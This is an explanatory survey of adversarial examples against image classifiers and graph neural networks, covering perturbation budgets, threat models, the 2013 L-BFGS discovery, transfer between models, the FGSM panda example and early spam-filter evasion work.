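# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and graph neural networks

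## What an adversarial example is, for images and for graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained machine learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard case is a photograph. A neural network labels the original correctly, and an attacker then adds a faint pattern to the pixels. A person sees the same object in both versions, but the network labels the second as something else. The new label is an error because the picture's true label has not changed. Researchers call the added pattern the perturbation, and the largest perturbation they allow the attacker is the budget.

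Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in deep image classifiers in 2013. In 2018 a group in Munich found something similar in graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as papers that cite each other or accounts with friendship links, partly from the links between them. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), has since counted more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024.

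*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the common reasons for studying these inputs. Some systems, such as spam filters and malware detectors, face real attackers. Attacks are also useful for finding rare faults. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the fault, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. The errors are also interesting in themselves, because networks that do as well as people on ordinary images do far worse than people on adversarial ones.

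### The classifier, its loss and two gradients

Most of the image experiments use one of three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly process them at 224 by 224 pixels.

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers. An image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that everything lies between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function that takes in the 3,072 numbers and returns one score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the raw scores, or logits, as $Z(x)$. A final step called softmax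 turns them into positive numbers that add up to one,

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

so that one can read them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest one. What the function does depends on its weights, written $\theta$: a large set of adjustable numbers, which training sets.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\ln F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is about 0.05 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.10. With ten classes, any loss above $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ means the network's label is wrong, because some other class must have a higher probability than the correct one.

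The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when one number increases slightly and all the others stay fixed. In training, these numbers are the network's weights. An algorithm keeps the images fixed and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, one for each colour value. Nudging each value up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative raises the loss. The same software routine computes both gradients, so anyone who has the network can compute the gradient for the input with little extra work.

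Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, put the two problems side by side:

$$\text{training: } \min_{\theta} L(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. Without this restriction the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could paste a picture of a truck over the dog.

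### Norms and budgets

Deciding which perturbations belong to $\Delta$ requires a measure of their size. The three common measures are all $L_p$ norms.

- $L_0$ is the number of entries of $\delta$ that differ from zero. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, but everybody calls it one.)
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

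A budget then has the form $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where the choice of $p$ matters as much as the number $\epsilon$. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is $8/255$ in $L_\infty$. It lets the attacker move every one of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the full range, with no limit on how many values move. If all of them move by the full 8 steps, the $L_2$ length of the perturbation is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or about 1.74, and no perturbation within this budget can be longer. The same change looks quite different depending on the norm:

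| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | $L_0$ (values changed) | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves 8 steps | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Every value moves 2 steps | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| One value goes from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard for image classifiers, set the budgets that most later work uses. They are $8/255$ in $L_\infty$ or 0.5 in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, and $4/255$ in $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by two steps of $1/255$, but not by three. $L_2$ budgets are not comparable across image sizes. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the ImageNet budget permits an $L_2$ length of about 6.1, even though it is half as large per value.

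These budgets do not guarantee that the change is invisible. Croce and colleagues say that the thresholds should keep the true label the same, which is a weaker requirement. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises $8/255$ as unrealistically strong because simple detection algorithms pick out almost all the images that the standard attack produces at that budget. But detection by software does not show that people can see the change. An attacker could also try to evade the detector, so its success against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence that the budget is too strong.

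The norms only crudely measure what people see. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same but can lie far outside every budget above. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and colleagues call the $L_p$ setting highly limited. They defend it as a minimum, arguing that a model that fails against small $L_p$ changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This seems right where the realistic attacker has more freedom than the budget allows. It is less obvious for an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign but has no access to the pixels the camera records.

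### Threat models

The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of the kind of attacker that a claim of robustness covers. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They insist on having one because without it, a defence's inventor can always dismiss a successful attack as outside the defence's scope, so nobody can test the defence.

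Attacks are classified by goal mainly as untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, so it raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, so it lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference is large on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. An untargeted attack can succeed by getting one terrier breed labelled as another, which is much easier than getting it labelled as an aeroplane, as a targeted attack might require.

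An attacker's capabilities include both the budget and the stage at which the attacker can act. NIST uses "evasion" for attacks that alter an input to a trained model and "poisoning" for attacks that interfere with training, most often by inserting or changing some of the training data. Nearly all the work on images in the following chapters concerns evasion. Limiting the size of the change is not always appropriate. Disguised malware, for example, may look nothing like the original program, provided it still does its damage.

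Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges from complete to almost none. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the gradient with respect to the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights, but may be able to submit inputs and read the probabilities, or see only the winning label, or may have no access to the model at all. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different situations, so the term alone does not specify what an attacker had.

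The white-box setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a random number drawn afresh for each input, but not the method. The setting is also useful in practice because a model that withstands attackers with full access also withstands those with less, while the reverse does not follow.

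### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ includes leaving the image unchanged, an image that the model already mislabels counts against both figures, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy is high. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at $8/255$ for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no special training.

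Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test images. Robust accuracy depends on the worst image in a huge set of altered versions of each test image. At $8/255$, each colour value can take up to 17 settings (8 steps down, 8 up, or unchanged), so a single picture has up to $17^{3072}$ versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. No one can check them all, and there is no general shortcut. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for $L_p$ budgets even when the network has a single layer.

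Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a model and counting the test images it still labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial versions of 40 of them. Anyone can confirm those 40 failures by feeding the altered images to the model. The model may be robust on the other 50, or the attack may have failed because it used too few steps, steps of the wrong size, or a gradient that the defence had made useless. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%. A better attack could lower that figure, so any robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true one.

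The stronger the attack, the closer this upper bound is to the true robust accuracy. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the previous ones failed. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses only the model's outputs. Certified methods prove, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and the share of images they can prove this for is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For most networks this bound is well below the best attack figure, so Croce and colleagues leave it off their leaderboard.

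### Graphs and the graph convolutional network

A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of the pairs. Researchers have tested most attacks on two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer. Cora has 2,708 research papers in seven subject classes, with 5,429 citation links. CiteSeer has 3,327 papers in six classes, with 4,732 links. Both are old and small by present standards but remain in use. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) test on both in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. Papers on attacks often keep only the largest connected piece of each graph, which for CiteSeer has 2,110 nodes. Some use a variant called Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes. Results from different papers are therefore not always for the same graph.

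The model's input consists of two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, with a 1 where two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In Cora, each row has 1,433 entries that record which words occur in the corresponding paper.

The task is node classification, with very few labels to learn from. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model 20 labelled papers per class. For Cora that makes 140 labels, about 5% of the nodes, and the model has to fill in the rest. It can do so because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, became the standard simple design, and each of its layers computes

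$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left( \hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)} \right), \qquad \text{where } \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}.$$

- $H^{(l)}$ is the table of node descriptions that enters layer $l$, one row per node. At the start it is the feature matrix, $H^{(0)} = X$.
- $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ with a 1 added along the diagonal, which links every node to itself so that its own description is not lost.
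- $\tilde{d}_i$ is the degree of node $i$, its number of links including the one to itself.
- $\hat{A}$ is $\tilde{A}$ with every link scaled down according to the degrees of the two nodes it joins.
- $W^{(l)}$ is the layer's weight matrix, which training sets and all nodes share.
- $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The network computes the new description of node $i$ by taking a weighted sum of the current descriptions of $i$ and its neighbours, multiplying it by $W^{(l)}$ and applying $\sigma$. The weight on neighbour $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$. If a paper has three citation links, then $\tilde{d}_i = 4$ and its own description has weight 1/4. A neighbour with three links also has weight 1/4, while one with 24 links has weight 1/10. Well-connected nodes therefore have less influence on each of their neighbours.

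Kipf and Welling used two layers, with a softmax in place of $\sigma$ at the end, and trained on the cross-entropy loss summed over the labelled nodes only. The output for a node therefore depends on everything within two links of it. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 55.9% for a two-layer network that had the features but no graph. The links, which an attacker can change, therefore added about 24 points of accuracy.

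### A budget for links

"Too small to notice" has at least a rough meaning for images, but it is hard to define for graphs. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) give two reasons in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which presented the first attack on a GCN. First, a link is either there or not, so a change can't be arbitrarily small. Second, nobody inspects a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, so a change can't be judged by whether a viewer would notice it. An $L_\infty$ budget is useless here because altering any entry of $A$ changes it by 1, the full range.

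What remains is counting. Zügner and colleagues write $A'$ and $X'$ for the altered matrices and limit the total number of changes to a budget $\Delta$ (here a number, where for images it was a set):

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

The first sum counts the feature entries the attacker flips, and the second counts the links added or deleted. Since every change has size 1, this is equivalent to an $L_0$ budget. For continuous features, Mafi and colleagues use the equivalent of $L_2$ length for the whole feature matrix.

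Even a small budget leaves the attacker many options. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so an attacker who may flip five of them can choose from about $5 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. The gradient is also less useful than it was for images, because it describes the effect of very small changes, while the attacker can only add or remove whole edges.

Limiting the number of changes does not always make them hard to notice. Five changes make little difference to a paper with 100 links, but they can outnumber the original links of a paper with two. With enough changes, the paper's place in the literature, or even its correct label, may no longer be the same. Zügner and colleagues thought that a count might not be enough, and also required the altered graph to pass statistical checks against the original.

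Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate on graphs. A test image normally plays no part in training, but in Cora the unlabelled papers are in the graph during training, and the model uses their features and links. An attacker who adds a link to one of these papers before training therefore changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues argue that the realistic test is to retrain the model on the altered graph. Experiments with a fixed model are easier to run, and both kinds appear in the literature.

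The other novelty is that an attacker can change how a node is classified without touching it, by altering its neighbours. A fraudster might use a few hijacked accounts to change how someone else's account is classified. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that, before anyone had run the experiment, it was not obvious whether links would make a classifier easier or harder to fool. A prediction that draws on many nodes might be harder to upset, or the effect of changing one node might spread to its neighbours.

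## The 2013 experiment that found them

Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, most of them at Google or New York University, were studying what deep networks had learned to see rather than looking for a weakness. *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes how the team searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network change its label. The team expected an obvious change to the background or the object's shape, but the changes were almost invisible.

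Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues explain why this was a surprise in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). A tiny change to a photograph does not normally alter what it shows. Many older classifiers rely on this, since they label a new input by its similarity to known ones. A deep network with low test error seemed to have learned this too, so it should give the correct class a high probability for every image within some small distance of a correctly classified one. Ordinary test sets rarely contain two images that close together, so test error does not measure this.

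### Searching for the nearest wrong label

The attack is a targeted one, starting from an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$. If $f$ is the function that returns the network's label, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

Under the first condition, the classifier must output the chosen wrong label. The second keeps all $m$ values in the valid range, so that the perturbed input is still an image. The attack looks for the shortest perturbation that meets both conditions, so the perturbation's length is an outcome of the search rather than a limit set in advance.

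As it stands the problem is very hard to solve. The label jumps from one class to another and stays constant in between, so it gives an algorithm no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the first condition and added the loss for the wrong label to the quantity they minimised:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(\theta, x+\delta, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^m.$$

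The constant $c$ sets how heavily the sum penalises a longer perturbation. (Carlini and Wagner restate the attack with the length squared, but the idea is the same.) For a given $c$, the team minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. "Box-constrained" means that the algorithm keeps every pixel within the valid range.

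A line search then finds the highest $c$ at which the network still returns $l$. A higher $c$ gives a perturbation too small to change the label to $l$, and a lower $c$ gives one that is longer than necessary. (The paper has "minimum $c$", apparently a slip, since $c$ multiplies the length.) With a convex loss, one whose surface is a single bowl, this procedure would find the shortest perturbation that produces $l$. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search may return a longer one. The distances in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest wrong label.

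### Ostriches and digits

In the paper's best-known pictures, AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich, Struthio camelus". According to the paper, the team picked the examples at random and discarded none. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, measured as the root-mean-square change per value (the $L_2$ length of the change divided by the square root of the number of values). That is about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale of an image file.

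The team also attacked a much larger network, which other researchers had trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. With a car detector on top, the network stopped recognising cars after similarly faint changes to the images. Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network they studied, they found a close adversarial example for every image they tried.

The detailed measurements are on MNIST. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each got 1.64% of ordinary test digits wrong, and an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to make it misread a digit. Since an MNIST image has 784 pixels, this is an $L_2$ length of about 1.6. Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were vulnerable too. A stronger penalty on their large weights raised the distortion needed from 0.062 to 0.14 but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

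To test whether any distortion of this size would cause errors, the team added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times the adversarial distortion. The digits became barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right, compared with none of the adversarial digits. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random testing would have made the networks look much more stable than they were.

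### The same examples fooled other networks

Accidental faults particular to each network could still explain these results. Training starts from random weights and stops at one of many possible solutions, so each network might have different faults, which a determined search would find. In that case, an adversarial example for one network should be harmless to another.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by giving each model the examples they had computed against the others. The table shows the error rates for five of their six models. The autoencoder model is a classifier on top of a network that first learned to reproduce its input.

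| Examples computed against | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9 | 100 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
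| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| *Random noise* | 0.1 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *Ordinary test digits* | 0 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The linear classifier with the strong penalty misclassifies a fifth of ordinary digits, so its error of 21 to 25% on other models' examples is weak evidence that those examples transfer. The two deeper networks provide better evidence. The smaller one misclassified 20.3% of the examples computed against the larger one, but made no errors on images with stronger random noise. Most examples still did not fool other models, and the highest error rates on the deeper networks came from much larger perturbations.

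But all these models had trained on the same 60,000 digits and might have learned the same quirks of that data. The team therefore split the training set into two separate halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half produced error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% on networks trained on the other, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for random noise of about the same size. The team then scaled up each perturbation, keeping its direction, until the distortion was 0.1. The error rates across halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate with random noise of that size stayed below 3%.

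This result is the paper's strongest evidence that adversarial examples matter. Two networks trained on entirely different images share some of the directions in which small changes cause errors, so the cause can't be the chance selection of training images or one unlucky training run. It could still be something the two halves of the data have in common, since both contain the same kind of digit, or the way such networks compute. An attacker can also exploit transfer by computing examples on one model and trying them on another.

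Szegedy and colleagues hoped that adversarial examples would be useful for training. They kept a changing pool of them in the training data of a small MNIST network and got its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the usual penalty on weights and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The test used ordinary digits, so these figures don't show whether the network had become harder to attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that such training was not yet practical, because each example required a separate search that took a lot of computation.

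### How far a network can stretch a small change

To explain the instability, the paper asks how much a network can magnify a change as it passes from layer to layer. A layer has a Lipschitz constant $S_k$ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than that factor. For a whole network $\phi$ with $n$ layers, the factors multiply:

$$\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\| \le S\,\|\delta\|, \qquad S = S_1 S_2 \cdots S_n.$$

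Each factor is easy to bound. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and replaces negative numbers with zero. The last two steps can't push two inputs further apart, so the factor is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. For AlexNet, the bounds were 2.75 for the first layer, 7 to 11 for the next four, and 3 to 4 for the last three. Their product is about 790,000.

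This bound is too weak to rule out instability. If the correct class leads by a margin $g$ in the final scores, the bound guarantees an unchanged label only for perturbations shorter than $g/(\sqrt{2}\,S)$. For a lead of 10, that length is less than 0.00001, far smaller than a one-step change in a single pixel.

But a large bound does not prove that a network is unstable, as *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* stresses. Multiplying the factors assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 100, but the two layers together leave both numbers unchanged. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found the argument unpersuasive for another reason in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two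 other papers* (2014). The Lipschitz constant is a global property, so it may reflect steepness far from any real photograph.

Szegedy and colleagues add that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but this is true only if the bound is small compared with the margin. Dividing all the weights and constants in the last layer by ten makes the bound ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margins equally and leaves every label the same, including the wrong ones. They also acknowledge that the bound does not explain why an example that fools one network can fool another.

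### Rare pockets

The paper also suggests a possible explanation for how a network can do so well on test images if there is an error right next to each of them. Adversarial examples may lie in "pockets" that have extremely low probability but are found near almost every image. The paper compares them to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. Random sampling would almost never land in a pocket, but an optimiser could search for one directly. The paper says it is not known how often such inputs occur.

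The noise experiment is consistent with small pockets of error, but it is equally consistent with large regions of error that lie in only a few directions. The paper's stretched perturbations are hard to reconcile with small pockets. Moving an image about 60% further in the same direction should carry it out of a small pocket, yet the attacked networks still misread every one of these digits. Experiments a year later also counted against pockets.

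Shalizi thought there was less to explain. A training set is finite, with big gaps around each point, and training rewards a network for its answers at those points and on similar data. Training doesn't require the label to stay constant under small changes, so the network may be doing exactly what its designers trained it to do. This explains why a network can be unstable, but not why networks trained on different images would be unstable in similar ways.

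### Who found them first

Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep networks, and date the field to work on spam filters in 2004. Many filters of the time scored each word by how much more often it occurred in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked any message whose total score was above a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) worked out the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring a message below the threshold, which they called the minimum cost camouflage. Szegedy's team later posed the same problem for images, with a different measure of cost.

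The contrast with random noise also has a precedent in spam filtering. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes attacks on his own filter that he had presented at MIT in 2004. When he added random words to a spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then sent 10,000 copies to one user, with hidden images that showed him which had arrived, and learned a small set of words that did work. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) found that an attacker who could send test messages could get half of the blocked spam past two kinds of filter by adding 30 well-chosen words. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam to the filters.

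These filters were linear, and some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could evade a classifier by following the gradient of its score, within a limit on the total change. The main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attack could only add keywords, since deleting content can break a file, but 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough against a linear classifier. Small neural networks resisted the attack at first only because their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, which left no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless files solved much of this problem. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had only a substitute classifier, trained on 100 other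 files.

Biggio and colleagues published their paper in September 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs on 21 December. Biggio and Roli describe the two as parallel discoveries from different premises, which seems fair. Biggio's group has the earlier claim to gradient attacks on non-linear classifiers and to transfer between models trained on different data. Biggio and Roli go too far when they also claim the first MNIST adversarial examples against non-linear models, because the September paper used a linear classifier in the experiment that turned a handwritten 3 into a "7".

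Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker would use the whole permitted change to make the error as confident as possible. The now standard practice of maximising the loss within a limit on the size of the change is closer to Biggio and Roli's approach. The December paper added the discovery that changes too faint to see could fool the best image classifiers of the day, and that some of these changes worked across architectures. ICLR (2024), the conference that had accepted the paper, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and wrote that it "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks".

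## One gradient step: the panda image and the argument from linearity

The L-BFGS attack of 2013 ran a separate search for every image. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single gradient was usually enough to fool a network. They offered this as evidence that deep networks were fragile because they were too linear, whereas the usual suspicion was that their non-linearity was to blame.

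### The best step on a straight slope

The attacker wants to raise the loss as far as possible within an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$. The loss of a deep network is too complicated to maximise directly, but close to the original image a straight-line approximation may do:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad \text{where } g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

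The first term does not depend on the perturbation, so only the sum matters. The budget limits each $\delta_i$ separately, so the attacker can choose them one at a time, adding $\epsilon$ where the slope $g_i$ is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ where it is negative:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Suppose an image had only three values, with slopes of 3, −0.5 and 0.1, and the budget were 0.01. FGSM would change the values by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and under the approximation the loss would rise by 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.036. Even the value with the shallow slope moves the full distance, because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each value separately. With an $L_2$ budget, the best step would be $\epsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which changes each value in proportion to its slope.

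The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one FGSM step, labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network labelled the perturbation alone "nematode" with only 8.2% confidence, so the attack did not work by overlaying a faint picture of a gibbon. The budget was 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own numerical scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, or one step out of 255. This is a quarter of the budget now usual for ImageNet.

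One picture is weak evidence, but the same method made several models misclassify most of the test images. Maxout networks, which appear twice in the table, have units that each return the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Test images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
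| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and anyone can see the change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. If every pixel changes by 0.25, the perturbation has an $L_2$ length of 7, more than four times the 1.6 that the L-BFGS search needed on a small network. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with $8/255$.

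### Many small changes that add up

The argument from linearity starts with a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Let there be $n$ inputs, and let $m$ be the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by

$$\sum_i \epsilon |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is then $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, which is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. The aligned change therefore produces about $\sqrt{n}$ times the shift of a random one, although both change each input by the same amount.

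An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and every value moves by $1/255$, random signs shift the weighted sum by about 0.015 and aligned signs by about 5.9. The aligned shift is larger by a factor of about 388, the square root of the number of values. If the sum is the lead of one class over another in the logits, the random change alters the odds between the two classes by about 1.5%, while the aligned change alters them by a factor of about 365. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, the ratio of the aligned shift to the random one is 28. That is the right order of magnitude for the 2013 experiment, where noise 16 times as large as the adversarial changes did less damage.

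Goodfellow and colleagues found further evidence for this by training a maxout network on digits with $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel at random. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% misclassified after training without the noise. Random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so the network had learned almost nothing about such directions.

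Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow's team point out that designers deliberately make them behave linearly, because linear parts are easier to train. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged, and designers of older networks with S-shaped units tuned those units to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve. If deep networks are also close to linear in their inputs, a perturbation that is optimal for a linear model should damage them too, and FGSM's perturbations do.

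They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. FGSM raised its error rate on MNIST to 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. This fits the linear explanation. RBF networks were not a practical defence, however, because their units generalise poorly, and the deeper models of a similar kind that the team tried to train had high error on the training set.

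### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If the score changes almost linearly, errors should fill whole regions of the input space, rather than the tiny scattered pockets suggested earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 steadily along its FGSM direction, forwards and backwards, and recorded the ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network gave the right label only in a narrow band around the original image, and wrong labels persisted over long stretches on either side. The result covers one image and one network, but it agrees with the 2013 finding that adversarial perturbations still work when lengthened.

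A linear score also keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so meaningless inputs should produce confident answers. The team tested this with 10,000 images of random noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, a linear classifier for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none.

Broad regions of error make transfer less surprising, since these regions will overlap in two models with roughly similar weights. By themselves, they do not explain why different models often give an adversarial image the *same* wrong label. Goodfellow's team proposed that all the networks resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same data. Such a classifier learns much the same weights from different samples of the data, so it also makes much the same errors.

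They tested this with adversarial examples computed against a deep maxout network. On examples that both it and a linear softmax classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear model agreed more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But people and machines both confuse a 4 with a 9 more readily than with a 0, so two models would agree on some mistakes even if they shared no linear behavior. The experiment doesn't measure agreement on ordinary errors, which would show how much to expect, and it covers only MNIST with a large perturbation budget.

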